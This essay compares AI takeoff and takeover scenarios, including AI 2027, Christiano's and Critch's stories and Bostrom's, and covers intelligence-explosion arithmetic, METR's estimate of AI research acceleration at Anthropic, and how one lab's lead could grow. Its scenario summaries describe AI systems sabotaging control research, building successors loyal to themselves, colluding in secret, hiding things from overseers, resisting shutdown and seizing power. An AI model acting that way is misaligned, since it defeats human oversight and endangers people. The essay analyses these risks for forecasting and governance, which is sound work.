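# Single decisive moments and fast takeoff in AI scenarios

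## What it means for an AI scenario to turn on one moment

An AI scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of concrete events, usually with dates, companies and governments. Think tanks, forecasters and AI safety researchers write scenarios to work out what might happen if AI systems match and then surpass people at most intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in practically every field. The transition from AGI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, and much of the disagreement among scenario writers is about how long it would last and who would be in control at the end.

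Many of the best-known AI scenarios have a decisive-moment plot, in which one short, datable event settles the outcome. A laboratory makes a breakthrough, one company pulls away from the others, or ten people take a vote, and the rest of the scenario follows from that event. Other scenarios have no such event. AI spreads through the economy for years, people hand over more and more decisions, and nobody could say afterwards on which day they lost control.

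### AI 2027 as the running example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In February 2027 China steals its current system, Agent-2. By March a successor, Agent-3, codes better than any human, and by September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research that no human can match. OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to keep its successors under control. Someone leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders. In October, with the Chinese project, DeepCent, two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario splits into two endings at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee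 votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AI systems make a secret deal, and in 2030 the resulting system wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and still has a superintelligence by April 2028, one that seems to do what its makers intend.

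A branch point is the place where the text splits. A point of no return is the time after which nobody can prevent an outcome, and it may pass unnoticed. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes in October 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control at December, during a cheerful holiday season with soaring GDP and new apps. Contingency is how much an outcome would have changed if one small event had gone differently. Two committee members changing their minds would turn one ending into the other, so *AI 2027* is extremely contingent by this measure.

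A scenario need not be its author's central forecast. Energy companies and climate scientists tend to publish scenarios in sets. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts sets such as Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the UN's climate panel with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a single story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Readers easily mistake a single story for a prediction, while a set lets them see that the authors are not betting on any one scenario. At best, a single story is the modal path, the most likely course of events, and even that can be improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11 per cent. It may still be likelier than any other equally detailed story.

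Dates work in a similar way. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, while their medians (the year by which each of them gave AGI even odds) were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, and every later year a little less, thinks 2027 is the most likely year but that AGI will probably come after it.

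### Quick and sudden are different things

A fast takeoff is one too quick for outside institutions to respond. Some writers mean a matter of days, while in *AI 2027* the passage from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes around a year. A continuous takeoff is one without a sudden jump above the earlier trend. A takeoff can be both, since progress can be too quick for institutions to respond without making such a jump.

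*AI 2027* tracks OpenBrain with a progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI doing research. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 in August and 50 in September. At 50, what would otherwise be a year of algorithmic progress takes about a week. Yet the growth steepens in stages, as each system helps to build the next. The multiplier rises by about 6 per cent a month during 2026, 15 per cent a month at the start of 2027 and 44 per cent a month from March to August, and then doubles in a single month. That last doubling comes with the arrival of Agent-4 and is the nearest thing in the series to a jump.

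Whether the whole curve counts as continuous depends on which earlier trend one extends. September 2027 is far above a straight line drawn through the early 2020s, but roughly on schedule for someone who had already allowed for an intelligence explosion, the accelerating progress that arises when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. I suspect a fair amount of the disagreement over "discontinuity" is about which trend to extend.

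Whether a single moment decides the outcome of a scenario depends more on how long takeoff lasts than on the shape of its curve. The committee's vote matters so much because the chances to reverse it run out within about two months. If the same smooth curve were spread over fifteen years, the committee could vote again, lose an election, or read the evidence properly.

### One breakthrough, one lab, one decision

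The plot comes in three forms. In the first, a technical advance changes the course of events. In March 2027, OpenBrain's automated researchers find a richer way for AI to think than written notes and a more efficient way for it to learn from hard problems, which produce Agent-3. In the second, one actor gets so far ahead that the others stop mattering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. An outcome is unipolar if one dominant actor or AI system shapes it, and multipolar if many do. In the third, the turn is a fateful decision, here the committee's vote.

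*AI 2027* contains all three, but other scenarios have only some of them. The "flash economy" scenario by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has a breakthrough but no dominant lab. Several AI systems become superintelligent within months, but the know-how spreads fast enough that no single system wins, and groups of them agree to divide the Earth into sectors. An older scenario of Kokotajlo's has a dominant project without a breakthrough. Progress is gradual, but one AI can buy more computing hardware and put more effort into improving itself, until it can defeat all opposition.

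The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has a decisive moment without a runaway lab or a sudden invention. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments choose to step in and delay it by ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal has companies in several countries scaling up slowly under a "verified slowdown", and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

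The forms should be kept apart because different evidence bears on each. How much AI speeds up AI research is relevant to the breakthrough, while the gap between the leading companies' models is relevant to the single lab. An author can also give up one form and keep the others. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives up the single lab. Because a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, it gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind.

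### Sorting the scenarios

In 2021 two researchers found that three variables were enough to distinguish seven scenarios of AI takeover. They defined AI takeover as a future where AI systems with goals that people would not want make the most consequential decisions.

One is speed, or whether capabilities jump suddenly and much faster than past progress would lead one to expect. (This combines two things that the previous section separated, so *AI 2027* would be hard to place.) Another is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The last is alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and what people want from it. The researchers distinguished two kinds of alignment failure. In an outer failure, the training objective itself is wrong and the system pursues it faithfully. For example, developers might reward a fall in reported crime when they wanted a fall in crime. In an inner failure,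 the system acquires a different goal during training, such as not being shut down.

Only two of the seven scenarios are fast. One is the scenario most readers remember from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the book has others. In it, a single AI system rapidly outstrips humans at everything in a world otherwise much like today's, and nobody can stop it after its intelligence explosion. The other fast scenario is Critch's flash economy. The remaining five are slow, and four of those are multipolar, so the most common type is gradual and has many actors.

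Three of those four come from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In part 1 of his *What Failure Looks Like*, society gives more and more tasks to systems that chase measurable stand-ins for what people value, until human goals have little influence, and there is no discrete point at which the process becomes irreversible. In part 2, the systems seek influence for their own ends and behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. In his *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, people patch the systems after each small scandal, and the patches work until the systems can control what their overseers see. The fourth is Critch's "production web", in which systems that maximise output gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, like drinking water. Kokotajlo's older scenario is the only slow one with a single winner.

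A later comparison of the same seven pointed out that if AI leaps ahead almost overnight, the author doesn't have to explain why nobody intervened, because nobody had time. In a slow scenario, people watch things go wrong for years and carry on regardless, so the author needs a reason, usually competition for profit or rivalry between states. Assuming a sudden leap lets the author leave out much of this politics and economics, but that doesn't make the assumption false.

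The seven do not cover everything either. In a survey from about that time, AI safety and governance researchers judged that Bostrom's scenario and the two parts of *What Failure Looks Like* accounted for roughly half of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause. Some scenarios also have no takeoff. *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), presents five futures. In one, which the Centre for Future Generations calls "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and ends up as cheap, useful, local tools.

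The table sets the seven beside four later scenarios.

| Scenario | Speed | Actors | Can a reader date the turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014), best-known scenario | Sudden | One AI system | Yes: the intelligence explosion |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 (2019) | Gradual | Many | No |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 (2019) | Gradual | Many | Yes: a cascade of failures in a crisis |
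| Kokotajlo, older scenario (2019) | Gradual | One pulls ahead | Roughly: when the leader can beat all rivals |
| Critch, flash economy (2021) | Sudden, over months | Many | Partly: a breakthrough starts it, and resistance is futile by the second year |
| Critch, production web (2021) | Gradual | Many | No |
| Christiano, *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021) | Gradual, then quicker | Many | Not clearly |
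| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* (2025) | About a year, in steps | One lab, one Chinese rival | Yes: the vote in October 2027 |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Plateau" (2025) | No takeoff | Many | No |
| AI Futures Project, rival superhuman AIs (2026) | Much as in *AI 2027* | Three labs a month apart | Not by one lab pulling away |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* (2026) | Slowed on purpose | Several companies and countries | Yes: the American and Chinese decision |

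The eleven rows are a selection, so they cannot show how common the decisive-moment plot is. Nine come from Christiano, Critch, or Kokotajlo and his group, and the famous scenarios were included because they are famous. The rows do show that a scenario can turn at a datable moment without a sudden takeoff or a single actor, as *AI 2040* and Part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like* both do.

### Forecast, story or tool

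The simplest explanation for why some authors write a decisive moment is that they expect one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, and in a footnote the AI Futures Project denies mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If we take the group at its word, it offers its plot as evidence of what some well-informed people think will happen.

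The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending by working forwards one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and they discarded the draft and started again many times. They wrote the slowdown ending later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and found it harder because they were steering towards a result. The two endings needed a point where they diverge, and a close vote is a convenient one. That could be a storytelling reason for the vote, though it does not make the vote unrealistic.

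A scenario can also be judged by its usefulness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding. By that standard, an improbable scenario with a sharp turn in it can still be useful, since it gives officials something definite to prepare for. *AI 2040* is openly a scenario of this kind. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, present it as a proposal and not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a scenario in which America makes only good choices while every other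 country behaves naturally. Alexander recalls one justification in particular, that the plan should serve as a minimum standard, so that voters ask for something better if a politician's idea leads to a worse outcome.

An author may center a scenario on one moment because they expect such a moment, because it helps the story, or because it helps readers make decisions. One text can have all three motives, but each should show up differently. An author who expects a decisive moment should also, when asked for numbers, give a high probability that some short event will settle the outcome. If the moment is there for the story, it should be less prominent in the same author's models and tables. If it is there to guide decisions, it should tend to come at a point where the intended reader has some power to act.

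## How AI that improves AI could produce a sudden breakthrough

The breakthrough in *AI 2027* results from a feedback loop in which each AI system helps build a better one. Writers have disagreed for decades about whether such a loop would run away within days, speed up over years or die out.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow but gave no timetable. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, borrowed the idea of criticality from nuclear physics to describe the point at which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. He expected superintelligence within weeks of that point. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*,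 defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes all three as the standard statements of the idea he argues against.

Also in 2008, Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which firms buy, sell and copy, so a single system would be unlikely to outgrow everyone else put together. Yudkowsky thought AI was a special case because an AI that improves itself also gets better at making further improvements. He also pointed to evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain gave humans abilities that no other ape has.

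Ten years later Christiano accepted that AI could speed up its own improvement, but not that this would begin suddenly. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, someone will build one that is decent at it, and that one will already speed up progress. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. He also thought human evolution was weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI. Natural selection did not favour technological skill as such, so a large gain could go unclaimed for a long time, whereas AI companies look for such gains.

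### A formula for the loop

Much of this disagreement fits into one formula. Call the level of a company's software S, and all the research it has done so far R. S covers whatever gets more capability out of the same chips, such as better algorithms and training methods. A common assumption is that S grows as a power of R:

S = R^r

The exponent r is the return on research. If r is 1, doubling total research makes the software twice as good. If r is 0.7, the same doubling makes it about 1.6 times as good, and if r is 1.5, about 2.8 times.

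Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the company buys no more chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research a month, so monthly research is proportional to S. Doubling S requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

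The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | about 3 weeks | about 26 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 7 years | about 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 59 per cent more work than the last, but the AI works 100 per cent faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 169 per cent more work, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

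At 1.5 the formula also gives infinitely many doublings within about 29 months. That is impossible, since there must be some limit to how much anyone can get out of a chip, so the formula has to fail before then. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen first, and how dramatic the explosion would be depends heavily on that number.

### The author picks the moment

All three curves rise without a jump. With r at 1.5, the software is twice as good as at the start after 6 months, 5 times as good after 12, 18 times after 18 and 188 times after 24. An author who thinks the world changes when software is 16 times better than at the start will date the decisive moment to about 17 months in, while one who sets the threshold at 1,000 times will date it to 26 months.

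The smooth curve can still look like a series of jumps from outside the company. If the company releases a new model every six months, its customers see improvements of 2, 2.5, 3.7 and then 10 times. The last release would look like a breakthrough, even though the researchers' ideas were no better than usual.

Forecasters and companies set similar thresholds for AI's contribution to AI research. The AI Futures Project watches for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, also includes a threshold. The company crosses it when overall progress runs twice as fast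 as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

People who agree on the definition can still disagree about when a company meets it. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the same week, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, both Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had leaned towards "not yet" for Anthropic's mid-July models.

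### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

In the takeoff forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues set out milestones on the way to superintelligence, estimate how long unaided human researchers would need to get from each to the next, and divide by how much AI speeds up research at that stage. A step that would take people ten years takes less than five months at 25 times the pace. Later steps are harder, but a step that would take people five times as long as an earlier one takes half the time if the speed-up is ten times as large. As in the formula, the result depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the work gets harder, but the forecast uses its authors' judgement in place of r.

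The first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a close reading of the forecast, gives the assumed research speed-up as 5 times at this milestone and 2,500 times by the arrival of superintelligence, which is almost seven years of research a day. Both figures are relative to how fast people would be making progress by then without AI, which might be slower than today because the easy ideas would be gone.

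AI researchers usually have more ideas than they can test, and testing one often means training a model with some change and seeing whether it does better. The skill of choosing useful tests is known as research taste. Second Thoughts imagines an AI that chooses experiments 10 times better, learns 5 times more from each, avoids the bugs that used to spoil half of them, and needs only a 25th of the computing power. Multiplied together, these gains give the figure of 2,500. Each would be a remarkable achievement on its own, and all four would have to happen within a year or so.

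I worry more about the start of the chain. Coding is only part of AI research, so automating 80 per cent of an engineer's work would not make research 5 times faster. To reach that speed, AI would have to take over much more of the research or choose better experiments than the experts do, with little help from the feedback loop, which has barely begun.

The companion forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives has a related weakness. Its original version gave a large share of the probability to a curve on which the length of tasks AI could handle first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that curve, task length becomes infinite within 45 months, however short the tasks are at the start. The predicted date therefore depended in good part on the choice of curve.

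### Computing power, experiments and slow tests

If AI makes researchers ten times faster and the company has the same number of chips, many of their extra ideas will have to wait to be tested. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. Doubling research output by adding only labour then takes four times the labour.

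If S speeds up only the labour, monthly research grows with the square root of S, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 12 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings take almost nine years instead of 26 months. The loop would accelerate only if r were above 2. The calculation underestimates the speed of progress in one way, because better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. The size of that reduction is one of the two sides' main disagreements.

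Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, makes a more general argument by modeling discovery as picking hypotheses from a pool and testing them. Intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how often a researcher spots the best hypothesis instead of guessing at random. In the model, it affects which test comes next but not how long a test takes. If one hypothesis in a hundred is good, a researcher scoring 0.9 finds a good one about 8 times as fast as a researcher scoring 0.1. If half of them are good, the first researcher is only about 1.7 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed 9 times, the ratio of the two scores.

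In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to make every discovery when a test took 1 unit, and 902 when a test took 100. If a unit were a day, that would be about nine days compared with two and a half years. A superintelligent researcher can therefore be far ahead of an ordinary one and still take years to make its discoveries if tests are slow.

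The cap of 9 depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Good scientists also invent cheaper tests, run many at once and add new hypotheses to the pool. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields, where tests are quick, are an exception, and much of AI research is digital. His argument is therefore weak against an intelligence explosion in software, although a long training run is also a slow test. It is stronger against what often comes next in these scenarios, such as a superintelligence that invents new biotechnology or nanotechnology within weeks.

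Slow tests could also matter for abilities that AI can't practise in a data centre. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a parking lot beside apartment buildings in San Francisco and discovered that its idle cars honked at one another through the night. Second Thoughts gives this as an example of how much developers learn only from real use. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is too quick for such learning, so its AI systems have to become superhuman at tasks like running a business with hardly any experience.

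### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly. For a period when people did all the research, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of total research. If software doubled twice while total research doubled once, r was 2. But AI companies were also buying many more chips in those years, so the record doesn't show what more researchers would have achieved with the same chips. r may also fall as the easy ideas run out.

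In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson built a larger model that also counted spending on chips. His median was about three years from AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, he and Tom Houlden considered software alone and estimated r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the model above, with a first doubling of six months, an r of 1.2 gives ten doublings in a little over three years. An r of 3.6 gives them in about 15 months, and an r of 0.4 in about 9,000 years. Davidson and Houlden guessed there was a 60 per cent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

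### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research came from AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first close look by outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews.

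METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. According to 凤凰网, the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

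METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered a lot when the speed-up began. People still ran the research. One researcher told METR that he used to need a day or two to code an idea and get it running, and that he now tried more ideas because AI did that part. Another sometimes handed ten ideas to AI agents at once.

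With other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR could also be underestimating the speed-up if further automation accelerates progress. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

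Anthropic's published figures were lower. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, the company's September system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

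The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers must mostly trust METR on the 80 per cent figure, whereas the 1.9 figure has a public curve behind it. Sarma and colleagues had already warned that companies might be reluctant to share this kind of information, which the researchers consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible discontinuities.

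### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra notes that capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She assumes that the speed of software progress grows with the square root of research labour, so this takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that doubling the pace today would take around 10 times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty.

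In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but the match is weaker support than it seems, because she assumed that AI had roughly doubled the pace to get 10, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its reliance on people judging their own speed-up, which they find difficult.

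Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, a multiplier of "more than 2" in the spring is far below 10 in the autumn, and the evidence for the rest of the increase is mostly the polls and the redacted material.

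### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is about what one gets by taking 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. In their reconstruction of *AI 2027*, progress reaches that pace around April 2027, so the real world would be about five months ahead of the scenario. (The 1.7 covers all AI progress. The scenario's progress multiplier counts only algorithms, so its numbers are larger.)

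In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending the staff's productivity estimates gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, is the median of their full simulation, counting only runs in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026.

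Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation put the chance of that much speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence is reasonable if the simulation is roughly right, but a surprise this large also suggests that something in it is wrong. The group looked for the mistake without reaching strong conclusions. The forecast also inherits all the uncertainty in METR's report. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times and AI caused 80 per cent of it, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24 times instead of 1.7.

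### Critics, and what would follow if METR is right

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasters rely too much on test scores. He infers from data OpenAI and Google published on their own real research tasks that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This counts against the 2027 dates, because a company can't replace its researchers with AI that is reliable only on such short tasks. It doesn't refute METR, because an assistant that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if its work is quick to check.

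Other explanations for the speed-up give AI less credit. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of those came out in 2024, when people still did nearly all the research. A new method can speed up progress without AI improving AI, and its effect may be a one-off.

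Even if METR is right about both the doubling and AI's part in it, the doubling alone can't show that progress will keep accelerating, because automating research raises the pace whatever r is. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but for this reason he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

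He reaches this view by considering each link in the feedback loop. Better AI has added far more research labour than he expected. That labour has sped up progress without faster growth in compute, which rules out the strictest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs. The last link, from more research to better AI, which r measures, looks only a little stronger to him than before. He thinks the evidence "could go either way", and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think we could handle that either.

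## How a lead could make one lab decide the outcome

One lab can decide the outcome only if it is ahead when progress speeds up and stays ahead until nobody can stop it. If five labs went through an intelligence explosion side by side, each would still face four rivals about as strong as itself.

### From a lead to a single dominant actor

Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will go through it together and none will ever be far ahead. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

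To judge how big a lead is realistic, he then looks at six technology races between states in the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Spies, published research and the knowledge that the technology was possible often helped the second country.

A short lead can become a large one if progress accelerates. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind, so the two takeoffs overlap. Suppose also that each project takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the AI contributes most of the work of improving itself, and only three months to do the rest. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists climbing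 a hill, where the gap widens once the first rider starts down the other side.

The last step is turning capability into control. Bostrom thinks a leader in this position could disable the competing projects and form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a dominant AI, a tyranny, a democracy, or a set of self-enforcing global norms. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might never use it, out of caution or conscience.

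### Kokotajlo's version for a gradual takeoff

Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to rule out a single winner, because no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's premise but put the chance that one AI project would be able to take over at 30 per cent or more.

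He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough.

To build such a lead, a company would keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. It would only need access to more discoveries than any single rival has, even if the rest of the world combined invented more. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that change slowly, so he doubted they would speed up nearly as much as research. He also thought investors would support the company through years without a profit. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home,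 but he considered a whole economy much leakier than a company.

One number in his sketch of a gradual takeoff is wrong. The leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for six months to be worth 30 years, so the sketch works only towards the upper end of Christiano's range.

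Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If a lab is three months ahead of its rival when AI starts making its research ten times faster, the size of its lead a year later depends on who else speeds up and when.

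| Who becomes ten times faster | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs on the same day | 3 | 9 days |
| Each lab when it reaches the same stage | 30 | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 111 | more than 9 years |

The middle row most resembles *AI 2027*. Before the acceleration, a rival three months behind trails by three months of progress at the old pace. Once the multiplier has been 10 for three months, the same rival trails by 30 months of progress at that pace. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up one after the other on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind.

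The effect is larger still with the multipliers in *AI 2027*, which are about 17 for July 2027, 25 for August and 50 for September. A rival following the same curve three months late would therefore trail by about 92 months, or nearly eight years, of algorithmic progress at the old pace. In early 2026, when the multiplier is 1.5, the same delay amounts to only four and a half months.

The top row shows what Kokotajlo had overlooked. If the leader makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from public research, most of its acceleration speeds up its rivals equally, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still thought a company could win if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at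 the start. But he had become less interested in decisive strategic advantage than in points of no return, which don't require any one actor to be ahead.

### How rivals keep up

How much of the acceleration labs share depends largely on how ideas spread between them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom listed several ways this happens, including conference papers, open code and the movement of staff and interns between companies. He also argued that a lab that forbade publishing would find hiring harder, because talented young researchers wanted to publish and make a name for themselves.

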